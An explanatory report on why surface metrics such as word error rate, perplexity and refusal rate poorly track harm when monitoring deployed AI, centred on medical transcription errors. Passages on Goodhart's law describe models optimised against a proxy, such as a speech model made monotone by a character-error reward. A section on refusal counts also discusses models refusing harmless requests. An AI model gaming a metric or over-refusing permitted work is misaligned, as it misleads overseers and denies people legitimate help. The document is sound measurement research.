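# When Error Rates Fail to Measure Harm: Word Error Rate, Perplexity and Refusal Counts in AI Monitoring

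## What do these metrics measure, and what is a consequential error?

Word error rate, the usual measure of how well a computer turns speech into text, is roughly the share of words the system gets wrong. Suppose a patient says "Um, I do not have chest pain." One transcript leaves out "um" and another leaves out "not". Each has one mistake in seven words, a word error rate of about 14%. Leaving out "um" doesn't change the meaning, but a doctor who reads the second transcript will think the patient has chest pain.

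Speech recognisers do make this mistake. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, mixed background noise into recorded medical consultations and ran them through a recogniser. In one consultation, the patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash" and the recogniser dropped the "don't". A language model then wrote a note from the transcript and recorded the rash as present.

Word error rate, translation scores, perplexity and refusal rate are surface metrics, meaning that a program computes them from the form of an output without judging the consequences. A program can score a million outputs in the time a physician needs to read a few, so people who run AI systems use these metrics as proxies for the harm they would rather measure. A proxy works only if it rises and falls with the harm, and the formulas don't guarantee that it will.

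### Monitoring and testing

Developers test a system in controlled conditions before release, and monitoring begins afterwards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring broadly as any measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. They consider testing before release valuable but too narrow, because a controlled test cannot reproduce the variety of real use and an AI system may respond differently to the same input.

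They sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Word error rate fits best under functionality, which covers whether the system still works as intended. But the institute's workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts, did not produce an agreed list of things to measure. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

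### Word error rate and translation scores

To compute a word error rate (WER), a program needs a reference, which is a correct transcript that people have made or checked. The program lines up the two texts word by word, using the fewest possible changes. It then counts substitutions (S, a wrong word), deletions (D, a missing word) and insertions (I, an extra word), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

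WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the reference is "take two tablets every morning before food" and the transcript is "take ten tablets morning before the food", "ten" is a substitution, the missing "every" is a deletion and the added "the" is an insertion. The WER is therefore 3/7, or 43%. The deletion and insertion are harmless, but the substitution makes the dose five times too large. The rate can also exceed 100%, because inserted words count as errors. If a recogniser turns "stop aspirin" into "please don't stop the aspirin", it makes three errors on a two-word reference, a WER of 150%.

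For a whole set of recordings, researchers usually add up all the errors and divide by all the reference words, which hides where the errors fell. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, give the example of a dictation of eleven sentences of similar length. If its WER is 9%, the mistakes may be scattered evenly, about one to a sentence of eleven words, or the system may have lost an entire sentence and got the other ten right. They tested eleven dictation systems, and two of them, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, were practically tied on English read aloud in a quiet room, at 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English they scored 34.7% and 8.8%, mostly because Zoom's system left out 28% of the words. (One speaker recorded all of this, and only 16 of the messages were whispers, so the exact gap is uncertain.)

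The error rate also depends on which text counts as correct. Mansoor and colleagues made two references for each English message, one of what the speaker meant to send and one of what the speaker actually said, including repeats and self-corrections. A transcript that keeps a spoken "um" is correct against the spoken reference but has an error against the intended one. The two references differed in 85 of 106 messages, by 4.2% of the words, so a system that transcribed every spoken word correctly would still show an error rate of about 4% against the intended text.

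Another option is to keep the same formula but count only the words that matter. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), which covers AI systems that bargain with carriers by phone, reports a separate error rate for sums of money alongside the ordinary WER, because "in a negotiation those are the words that cost money". This seems sensible where someone can list the dangerous words in advance, but that is harder in a medical conversation. In another of the recordings that Jiang and colleagues used, a patient could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless, but the transcript had "three or four steps". Few people would have listed "stairs" as a dangerous word.

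Machine translation has similar scores. The best known is BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a machine translation shares with human reference translations. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) modelled BLEU on word error rate. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to predict people's ratings of translations from the source text, the machine's version and a reference.

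All of this assumes that the reference is right. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) checked that assumption in *REBEAL* using the WMT campaigns, a long-running series of translation contests in which annotators mark errors in the human reference as well as the machine output. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments had at least one marked error, so a system can lose points for a correct translation where the reference is wrong. The human translation still ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

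### Perplexity

A language model works through text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that did come next. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page from a company that hosts AI models and software, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For t tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₜ:

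Perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ) / t )

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, which average −1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the negated average, exp(1.39), which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

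Perplexity depends on how the software splits text into tokens, so comparing models with different token sets is risky. It also depends on how much preceding text the model sees. Hugging Face measured GPT-2 Large on the same standard collection of text in two ways. It got 19.44 when it cut the text into separate chunks and 16.44 when it used overlapping chunks, which gave the model more context for each prediction.

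The formula for perplexity has no term for truth. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) describes perplexity as a measure of the model's "surprise" and points out that it mixes confidence with correctness. A model that gets more tokens wrong can still have the lower perplexity if its confidence is better calibrated. A false statement in familiar wording may well have lower perplexity than a true one in odd wording.

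### Refusal rate

Refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. A chatbot that declines 30 out of 1,000 requests has a refusal rate of 3%, but it is hard to decide what counts as declining.

The easiest way to count refusals is to look at how each answer begins. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a program compares the opening of each answer with a list of standard refusal phrases and flags any answer that comes close enough, whatever follows. This method counts an answer as a refusal even if it opens with a stock apology and then gives all the help requested, and it probably misses polite answers that contain nothing useful.

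Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put 141 biology research prompts to 19 language models and had other language models sort the 13,389 answers into five classes. Of these answers, 52.8% complied fully, 15.8% complied in part, with caveats and omissions, 1.1% deflected the request, 29.1% declined outright, and 1.3% were unresponsive (off-topic, cut off or empty). The refusal rate depends heavily on which classes count as refusals. It is 30.2% with outright refusals and deflections, 31.5% if unresponsive answers are added, and 47.3% if partial compliance is added as well. *RefusalBench* itself uses two definitions. Its methods section builds the headline rate from outright refusals and unresponsive answers, which would come to 30.4%, while its results section uses refusals and deflections.

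Which requests are counted matters just as much. *Dialectics of Alignment* counts refusals of harmless requests, where a high rate is a fault, but developers want a high rate on requests for help with a weapon. Live traffic contains both kinds, and a plain refusal rate combines them into one figure.

### Live use has no reference

A laboratory can compute WER because it has recordings with checked transcripts, but live traffic has no such transcripts. A clinic that already had a correct transcript of every consultation wouldn't need a machine to produce one. *Read What You Hear* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names this dependence on human-made references as the main limit on WER at scale. Refusal rate and perplexity don't need references, since a program can compute the first from the answers and the second from the model's own probabilities. For transcripts and translations, operators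 have to find a substitute for the references.

They can have people check a sample. This comes closest to the laboratory method, but an affordable sample will often miss rare errors. If one note in a thousand contains a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 300 notes has about a 74% chance of containing none. They can also use a sample to calibrate cheaper signals that then cover everything else. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) takes this approach for translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture.

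Another option is the system's own confidence. A recogniser assigns a probability to each token it writes, much as a language model does, and *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) calls these probabilities a straightforward way to estimate confidence in recent models. *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025) compared confidence with BLEU on ten sets of Swiss German speech that people had transcribed, and found a nearly linear relationship, in which a confidence of 0.9 predicts a BLEU of about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The project then used this relationship to score 801 hours of parliamentary speech. But Li and colleagues note that confidence scores are often badly calibrated and too high. This method will miss mistakes that the recogniser makes with high confidence.

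Some operators measure how much of a draft users change. This is easy because the software can compare the draft with the saved version. But users also edit for style, and they can only fix what they notice. A doctor who rewrites three clumsy sentences and overlooks a missing "not" has made many edits without making the draft any safer.

Finally, a second model can grade the output. One version of COMET leaves the reference out of its input, as *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains. Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, trained a model to predict WER from the audio and the transcript. Li and colleagues use a text-to-speech model to compute how probable the recorded sound would be if the transcript were correct. Where that probability drops, the transcript probably has a wrong word.

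Even if these methods predicted WER perfectly, they would not measure how consequential the errors are, because WER gives an error on "um" the same weight as an error on "not".

### Consequential errors and harm

*Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a missing filler word has little impact while a missing negation may alter the meaning, but it leaves this difference outside its scope. The word error rate formula doesn't separate out consequential errors, which are errors that could harm someone by changing what a reader, patient or user believes or does, or what a later system does.

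Whether an error is consequential therefore depends on who uses the text and for what. The rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe, a system that listens to the consultation and drafts the note, wrote "Continue tacrolimus." The doctor might well catch that error, but a colleague who sees the note a month later has no reason to doubt it.

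The harm in that example is potential harm, meaning harm that a reviewer thinks could follow from an error. Observed harm is harm that did follow. The OECD makes a similar distinction in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), which calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards".

Nearly all the evidence on surface metrics and harm concerns potential harm. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) showed two clinicians pairs of correct and faulty transcripts. They asked whether the error would have changed the clinicians' understanding of the patient's condition if it had gone uncorrected and they had relied on the transcript alone. Jiang and colleagues had a language model grade each note from 1 to 5, with low grades for errors that could plausibly increase risk or lead to harmful action. Their recordings came from simulated consultations,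 so no patient could have been harmed.

Judgements of this kind can err in both directions. They overstate the harm when a doctor remembers the conversation and corrects the note. They understate it when a reviewer sees one excerpt and cannot know that three later letters will repeat the mistake. (Reviewers also disagree about how serious an error is.)

Observed harm would be stronger evidence, but few people are in a position to record it. One reason, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, is that patients and front-line staff may not know when AI is influencing care, so they have trouble recognising a problem, let alone reporting it. Even when someone reports an injury, an investigator has to trace it to a wrong word in a note, and if the clinic has deleted the recording, there may be nothing to check the note against.

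## Why can error counts and harm move apart?

Total harm depends on how many errors there are and how much harm each one does. WER reflects only the number of errors, so it can fall while harm rises if the remaining errors are worse.

### Harm as a count times an average cost

Suppose a transcription system makes k types of error, such as missing filler words, misspelt names and wrong doses. Let n₁ be the number of errors of type 1, and c₁ the average harm that one of them does, allowing for the chance that someone catches it first. The expected harm is the sum over all types:

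H = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … + nₖcₖ

If N is the total number of errors, then H divided by N is the average cost of an error, c. So:

H = N × c

For a text of a given length, WER is proportional to the number of errors, N, and doesn't depend on the average harm per error, c. That average depends on the share of each type of error in the total and on how people use the text. If doctors stop proofreading their notes, a wrong dose that they used to correct may reach the pharmacy, and c rises although the recogniser hasn't changed.

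Now compare two periods, with N and c in the earlier one and N′ and c′ in the later one. The change in harm has a part due to the count and a part due to the average cost:

H′ − H = (N′ − N) × (c + c′)/2 + (c′ − c) × (N + N′)/2

Multiplying out the right-hand side leaves N′c′ − Nc, because the other terms cancel. If the mix of errors and the harm from each type stay the same, c′ equals c, the part due to the change in average harm per error is zero, and total harm changes by the same percentage as the count. If the count falls but the mix shifts towards more harmful errors, total harm falls by a smaller percentage or even rises. Halving WER still reduces total harm unless the average harm per error at least doubles, but a rise of about 11% in that average is enough to cancel a 10% drop in WER.

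Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) give real figures for the formula in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They took 217 notes that doctors at two US health care organisations dictated in 2016 and counted the errors at three stages. Two physicians decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning that the error could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect the patient's care.

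| Stage | Errors | Clinically significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser's draft | 8,161 | 468 | 5.7% |
| After a transcriptionist's edits | 461 | 41 | 8.9% |
| Signed by the doctor | 328 | 21 | 6.4% |

If a significant error counts as 1 unit of harm and any other error as 0, then H is the number of significant errors and c is their share of all errors. The transcriptionists reduced H by 427. The fall in the error count lowered H by about 563, and the rise in average harm per error added back about 136. They removed a larger share of the harmless errors than of the significant ones, but they removed so many of both that harm fell by 91%, almost as much as the count (94%). The doctors' review, by contrast, cut the count by only 29% but significant errors by 49%, so the fall in the count understated the benefit.

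### Two transcripts of one consultation

A transcript with fewer errors can also be more harmful. Consider two transcripts of a hypothetical 1,000-word consultation. Transcript A has 50 trivial errors, such as a missing "um" or "a" instead of "the". Transcript B has 18 trivial errors and two grave ones. It gives a dose as "fifty milligrams" when the doctor said "fifteen", and it drops the "not" from "I have not been taking the warfarin" (a drug that prevents blood clots). Let a trivial error have a severity weight of 1, because it delays the reader for a moment, and a grave error a weight of 100.

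| | Transcript A | Transcript B |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 12 | 6 |
| Deletions | 30 | 11 |
| Insertions | 8 | 3 |
| WER | 50/1,000 = 5% | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| Trivial errors × 1 | 50 | 18 |
| Grave errors × 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Weighted harm (H) | 50 | 218 |
| Average cost (c) | 1 | 10.9 |

Transcript B has a 60% lower WER than A but more than four times the weighted harm. By the formula above, B's fewer errors lower the harm by 178.5, and its higher average harm per error raises it by 346.5, for a net increase of 168.

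The weight of 100 is arbitrary, but the ranking doesn't depend much on it. If a grave error has weight w, B's harm is 18 + 2w, which exceeds A's 50 whenever w is above 16. Anyone who thinks a wrong dose is more than 16 times as bad as a missing "um" should prefer transcript A.

Another choice is to use the labels that Ellis and colleagues gave their clinicians: 0 for an error that leaves the reader's understanding of the patient unchanged, 1 for one that changes it with minimal clinical impact, and 2 for one with significant impact. With these labels as weights, A scores 0 and B scores 4. No number of missing "ums" could then outweigh a wrong dose, but two minor misunderstandings would equal one, which seems too lenient. (How to choose weights is a problem of its own.)

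### Rare grave errors barely move the count

Grave errors are usually a small share of the errors in real transcripts, so they can become much more common without visibly changing WER. Suppose a recogniser makes 50 errors per 1,000 words and one error in 500 is grave. If the grave errors triple and nothing else changes, WER rises only from 5.00% to 5.02%, but harm rises by a third under the weights from the example above.

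Error counts can also hide an improvement. Some newer recognisers contain a large language model, whose predictions of likely text can override the audio. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes recognisers that translated speech they should have transcribed, treated a spoken "please translate" as an instruction, repeated a phrase many times or left out most of what the speaker said. The paper's fix takes the tokens that the recogniser rates nearly as likely as its first choice and picks the one that best matches the audio.

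They tried the fix on four recognisers, using recordings that had already triggered these failures. According to an automatic detector, it removed between 38.8% and 57.1% of them, depending on the recogniser. On ordinary test recordings, word and character error rates rose or fell by less than 0.2 percentage points, so someone who looked only at those rates would see no reason to install the fix. The detector overstated the benefit. Of the 3,997 outputs that it no longer flagged, only 28.8% were faithful transcripts, 52.0% had ordinary errors, and the rest still contained a serious failure. These results also can't be used to estimate how common such failures are in normal use, because the researchers chose recordings that had triggered them.

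Trivial errors can also make a system look far worse than it is. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 speech recognition models and used a language model to label hallucinations, which are passages with no basis in the audio. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 65.3% on simulated air traffic control speech, twice its 32.4% on recordings made in homes. But it hallucinated at similar rates, in 17.6% of the air traffic control examples and 15.8% of the home examples. Much of the difference in WER came from number formats, since writing "23" where the reference has "two three" counts as an error.

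### More fluent systems make different errors

Replacing a recogniser usually changes the mix of errors as well as the number. On medical dialogues, Atwany's team found that Qwen2-Audio, a model built around a language model, had a lower WER than HuBERT, which has no text-generating part (25.5% against 32.2%). Yet Qwen2-Audio hallucinated in 22.8% of the examples and HuBERT in 12.0%. These rates are rough, because the model that labelled the hallucinations agreed with a human annotator only 60% of the time, while two humans agreed 71% of the time. A hallucination isn't necessarily harmful, but readers are less likely to suspect an error in a fluent invented sentence than in a string of misspelt words.

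The clearest measurements of this come from optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images. Its usual metric is character error rate (CER), which applies the WER formula to characters. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) used a language model to rate the severity of each wrong character, from 0 for a cosmetic change to 1 for an error that reads well and leaves no clue to the original. The paper's weighted rate is the sum of these severities divided by the length of the reference, while CER divides the number of errors by the same length. The weighted rate divided by CER is therefore the average severity of an error, which corresponds to c in the formula above.

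In one of their examples, two OCR outputs each have one wrong letter. Readers can see at once that "strategicallv" should be "strategically", but they have no way of knowing that "ACFD" should be "AGFD", the acronym of a government agency.

Newer OCR often uses vision-language models, which take in an image and write text much as a chatbot does. In printed German, 30% of their letter errors produced another real word, compared with 4% for older OCR programs. In printed French it was 30% against 7%. A spelling checker will catch "bv" for "by", but it won't catch "has" for "had". (Printed English was an exception, at 14% against 18%.)

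The evidence is mixed on whether fluent systems make more severe errors on average. Nguyen and Zang also compared lines on which a vision-language model and EasyOCR, an older program, made the same number of errors. The vision-language models' errors were more severe on average in Chinese and Vietnamese, and mostly less severe in English, French and Spanish. Only 8 of the 24 comparisons were statistically significant. The grading scale also rates an error as more severe when it forms a valid word, so part of the result for real-word errors comes from the scale itself. A new system's errors may therefore be more or less severe on average than the old one's, and the error count alone doesn't show which.

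### Averages over groups and languages

A single WER for all users is an average in which the largest group counts most. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial recognisers on English speakers from the US Pacific Northwest. Their average WER was 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers. IBM's system had the widest gap, with 21% for both Caucasian and African American speakers and 35% for ChicanX speakers.

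Average WER can improve while the system gets worse for one group. Suppose 90% of the words come from a group whose WER falls from 15% to 12%, and 10% from a group whose WER rises from 23% to 30%. Overall WER falls from 15.8% to 13.8%. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites multilingual research in which gaps persisted or widened for the worst-served speakers as average WER improved.

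Separate error rates for each group would reveal those gaps, but they would still miss differences in how much harm each error does. In Nguyen and Zang's data, the average severity of a character error ranged from 0.26 in English to 0.74 in Telugu, a language of southern India. In Telugu, a wrong mark on a letter often does nearly as much damage as a wrong letter, whereas in Spanish it does almost none. At the same CER, a Telugu text would therefore have almost three times the weighted damage of an English one. Human readers checked the severities only in English, Vietnamese and Chinese, so the Telugu figure relies on the model's ratings alone.

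A test's average score can also hide changes in individual answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models that had been compressed to make them cheaper to run with the originals. Up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out, so accuracy changed by no more than 2%. If the newly wrong answers were about drug interactions and the newly right ones were about film trivia, harm would increase with no change in accuracy.

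### Goodhart's law

Vendors compete on error rates and developers train systems to lower them, which can weaken any link between the metric and the harm. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces that version to Keith Hoskin and credits Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

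Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind can occur without bad intentions. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so whoever picks the highest scorer picks partly for the error. A hospital that tests thirty recognisers and buys the one with the lowest WER will probably find that it performs worse in use than in the test. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this effect is weak if the proxy's errors follow a normal distribution. But if very large errors are common enough, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so choosing a higher score tends to mean choosing a worse system. The gap between WER and harm might follow this second pattern, because a few transcription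 errors are far more harmful than the rest, but that is a conjecture.

A system can also select among its own outputs. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked the entries to a translation contest by automatic metrics. They warned that this ranking might favour systems that re-rank their own candidate translations, for example with an automatic estimate of quality, and planned to replace it with a ranking by human evaluators.

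Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a range where the usual relationship between a measure and its goal no longer holds. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) seem to show this in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, which describes a Korean text-to-speech model for call centres. They had a speech recogniser transcribe the model's output and rewarded the model mainly for a low character error rate. The rate fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, the lowest of any system they tested. But the voice became monotone, and its Elo rating, based on blind comparisons by 27 listeners, fell from 1150 to 754, also the lowest of any system. They then trained the original model on a few hundred human preferences instead. The best version was rated 1190, although its character error rate was 3.60%, higher than the original model's. A monotone voice is unlikely to be dangerous, but the same thing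 could happen with a quality that matters more.

The damage is often milder than this. Japanese characters called kanji can have several pronunciations, and a speech recogniser may write the right character even when a synthetic voice has mispronounced it. In *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a speech model to lower the ordinary character error rate and another to lower an error rate computed on a phonetic transcript. The ordinary rate fell from 6.08% to almost the same level in both copies (4.10% and 4.15%). The error rate on the kanji readings they tested fell from 10.77% to 9.65% in the copy trained on the ordinary rate, and to 7.17% in the other. Training on the ordinary rate did improve the kanji readings, but much less than the fall in that rate suggested.

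In the causal kind of Goodhart's law, someone changes the metric, or something correlated with it, without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces long answers that are no better. Similarly, a developer could strip filler words from both the transcript and the reference before scoring, which would lower WER without correcting any wrong doses in the transcript.

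The adversarial kind involves another party with its own aims. A vendor who knows that hospitals choose products by WER on a public test set has a reason to tune its product to that test set, regardless of how the product performs in the clinic.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that all these effects grow as people put more effort into optimising the proxy. An error rate is therefore safer when a hospital only monitors it than when someone uses it to award a contract or train the next model.

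### When a count does track harm

Counting errors can be useful because trivial and grave errors often have the same cause. Background noise or a weak model makes a recogniser miss more "ums" and more "nots". If noise doubles every type of error, the number of errors, N, doubles, the average harm per error, c, stays the same, and total harm doubles. The count is then a good guide to harm, even though it doesn't measure severity.

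There is decent evidence that error rates and serious errors can rise together. On the medical dialogues that Atwany and colleagues used, the smallest Whisper model had a WER of 32.8% and hallucinated in 16.8% of examples, compared with 19.2% and 4.5% for Whisper large-v3. Across their test sets, both rates rose as the recordings became less like the baseline recordings. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern across types of note. In the recogniser's drafts, discharge summaries had the most errors per word and the most clinically significant ones, followed by office notes and then operative notes.

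The strongest result in favour of counting errors comes from OCR. Nguyen and Zang asked readers to rate whole transcriptions for severity. A plain character error rate that ignored the most obviously harmless errors, those in spaces, punctuation and capitals, had rank correlations with the ratings of 0.93 in English, 0.90 in Vietnamese and 0.76 in Chinese. Their severity-weighted rate did no better, at 0.89, 0.87 and 0.76.

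But those transcriptions ranged from nearly perfect to very bad, and almost any sensible metric can tell the two apart. The count did worse in close cases. On pairs of transcriptions that the weighted rate and the unadjusted CER ranked in opposite orders, English readers agreed with the weighted rate 71% of the time and with the adjusted CER 58% of the time. In Chinese the figures were 78% and 60%, though in Vietnamese there was no real difference. WER had a similar limit when used to compare Whisper models. On the medical dialogues, large-v2 had a lower WER than the much smaller small.en (20.0% against 21.5%) but hallucinated slightly more often (6.9% against 6.7%). That 1.5-point gap in WER didn't indicate which model hallucinated less, although the 13.6-point gap did.

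A link that comes from a shared cause also weakens when the cause stops varying. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose scores are correlated because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, the scores will probably be less correlated. Likewise, if a clinic buys good microphones and noise stops being a problem, the remaining variation in WER will come from other things, such as how often patients say "um", and may have little to do with harm.

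An error count is the most reliable guide to harm when one system does the same job for the same mix of users, nobody is rewarded for lowering the number, and the change is large. If a clinic's WER doubles in a week under those conditions, something has probably broken and patients are probably at greater risk. Comparing two different systems is harder because they may make different kinds of errors. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that two attack success rates (the share of adversarial requests that get a disallowed answer) support a conclusion about safety only if they validly measure comparable things. A hospital offered a new recogniser with a 10% lower WER would need someone to grade a sample of errors from both systems before calling the new one safer.

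## Does a lower word error rate make a medical transcript safer?

A much lower word error rate (WER) usually goes with safer medical transcripts, but a slightly lower one may not. The best evidence comes from two studies that graded errors by their clinical consequences. Ellis and colleagues graded single utterances and found that WER was a poor guide to which errors mattered. Jiang and colleagues compared the same consultations at different noise levels. WER ranked the noise levels in nearly the right order of safety, but unsafe notes doubled when WER rose by less than one percentage point.

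### Grading single utterances

Ellis and colleagues used the patients' side of 42 English conversations. Half were real calls in which Dora, an AI telephone agent, followed up patients after cataract surgery. The other half were mock general practice consultations from the public PriMock57 collection. Google's Chirp recogniser transcribed the Dora calls and Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed the mock consultations.

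From these they took 298 utterances that contained errors. Two clinicians read each faulty version next to the correct one, with the preceding few turns of conversation, and labelled its clinical impact 0 (none), 1 (minimal) or 2 (significant). In the instructions' worked examples, changing "it's not painful, just a bit gritty" to "it's painful" is labelled 2, and wrongly suggesting that a patient who smokes now and then also vapes is labelled 1.

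The clinicians agreed on 79% of the utterances, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Most of their disagreements were over whether to label an utterance 0 or 1. They then met and settled on a final label for each utterance. Both were ophthalmologists, so their expertise suited the cataract calls, but 175 of the 298 utterances came from general practice.

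The researchers compared 28 automatic metrics with the final labels, after removing filler words such as "um", which left 278 utterances with errors. Their main analysis compared each metric's average score for significant errors with its average for harmless ones. They also calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the utterance with the higher WER always has the more serious label, and 0 if the rankings agree as often as they disagree. Three labels produce many ties, so even a metric that separated the labels perfectly would normally score below 1. The table gives the absolute value of tau for some of the metrics.

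| Metric | What it compares | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Shared phrases of up to four words | 0.13 |
| WER | Wrong words | 0.21 |
| Character error rate | Wrong characters | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of words in context | 0.23 |
| chrF | Shared strings of characters | 0.29 |
| BLEURT | Predicted human rating | 0.37 |
| NLI XSmall | Whether each text implies the other | 0.42 |

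WER was 15 percentage points higher, on average, for utterances with significant errors than for those with harmless ones, so it did carry some information about harm. The best metric used a small language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. That training probably helps it catch lost negations, because "it's painful" doesn't follow from "it's not painful". But its tau was 0.42, so it still ranked many utterances in the wrong order.

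In one pair of examples, all 28 metrics gave the better score to the transcript that clinicians rated worse. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips were swelling or their throat was closing up, which are signs of a dangerous allergic reaction. The patient said "Not throat" and went on to describe a feeling in the lips. The recogniser wrote "not so". The WER was 12%, but the clinicians labelled the error a 2, since a reader can't tell what the patient was denying. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which the recogniser wrote as "it's sitting fine actually". The WER was 33%, but the clinicians labelled the error a 0.

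### How the choice of utterances affects the result

The researchers left out every utterance that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly, and added mock-consultation utterances with a WER of at least 40% to cover a wide range of quality. As a result, the sample's average WER was 51%, far higher than a usable medical scribe would have.

Leaving out the perfect transcripts makes WER look like a worse measure of harm. Suppose a recogniser transcribes 400 utterances, 300 of them perfectly, 80 with harmless errors and 20 with grave ones. Suppose also that WER is unrelated to whether an error is grave or harmless. Pairing each of the 20 transcripts that have grave errors with each of the 80 that have harmless ones gives 1,600 pairs, and the graver transcript will have the higher WER in only half of them. Pairing the 20 with the 300 perfect transcripts adds 6,000 pairs, and the graver transcript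 will have the higher WER in all of these, because a perfect transcript has a WER of zero. WER would then rank 89% of all the pairs correctly.

Adding utterances with a high WER probably has the opposite effect. When a recogniser gets most of the words wrong, the meaning is often lost too, so a sample with many of these will tend to show a stronger correlation than a random sample of utterances with errors. The paper doesn't report enough to work out which effect is larger.

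The study is good evidence that once an utterance contains an error, WER is a poor indicator of how much the error matters. It is much weaker evidence about whether a recogniser with a lower overall WER does less harm, since most of the benefit of a better recogniser may come from utterances it gets completely right. The study also left out everything the doctors said, including any instructions about doses.

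### A language model as judge

Because the metrics did poorly, Ellis and colleagues built an LLM judge, a language model that reads both versions of a conversation and assigns a label from 0 to 2. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a method called GEPA to write its instructions. GEPA tries the current instructions on a few examples, has a language model revise them using feedback on the mistakes, and keeps the versions that do well on separate examples. They used 218 utterances to improve the instructions, 30 to choose among versions and 50 for the final test.

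GEPA needs a score for each answer, and the researchers chose the scores to reflect the seriousness of different mistakes:

| Clinicians' label | Judge's label 0 | Judge's label 1 | Judge's label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

If the judge labels a significant error as harmless, it scores −1.2 instead of the 1.5 it would get for a correct label, a loss of 2.7. If it labels a harmless error as significant, it scores −1.0 instead of 1.2, a loss of 2.2. The paper describes the penalty for missing a critical error as heavy, but it is only about 1.2 times the penalty for a false alarm, and a hospital would probably want a much larger difference.

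On the 50 test utterances, the judge matched the final label 45 times (90%), with a kappa of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.93). One clinician's original labels matched 94% of the time and the other's 80%. This comparison favors the clinicians, because they had agreed the final labels between themselves. However, the researchers split the data by utterance, apparently not by conversation, so many test utterances probably came from conversations that GEPA had already used.

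The scores for each label imply that two of the judge's five mistakes confused a harmless error with a significant one. The better clinician made three mistakes, all between neighbouring labels, and the other made ten, five of which confused harmless and significant errors.

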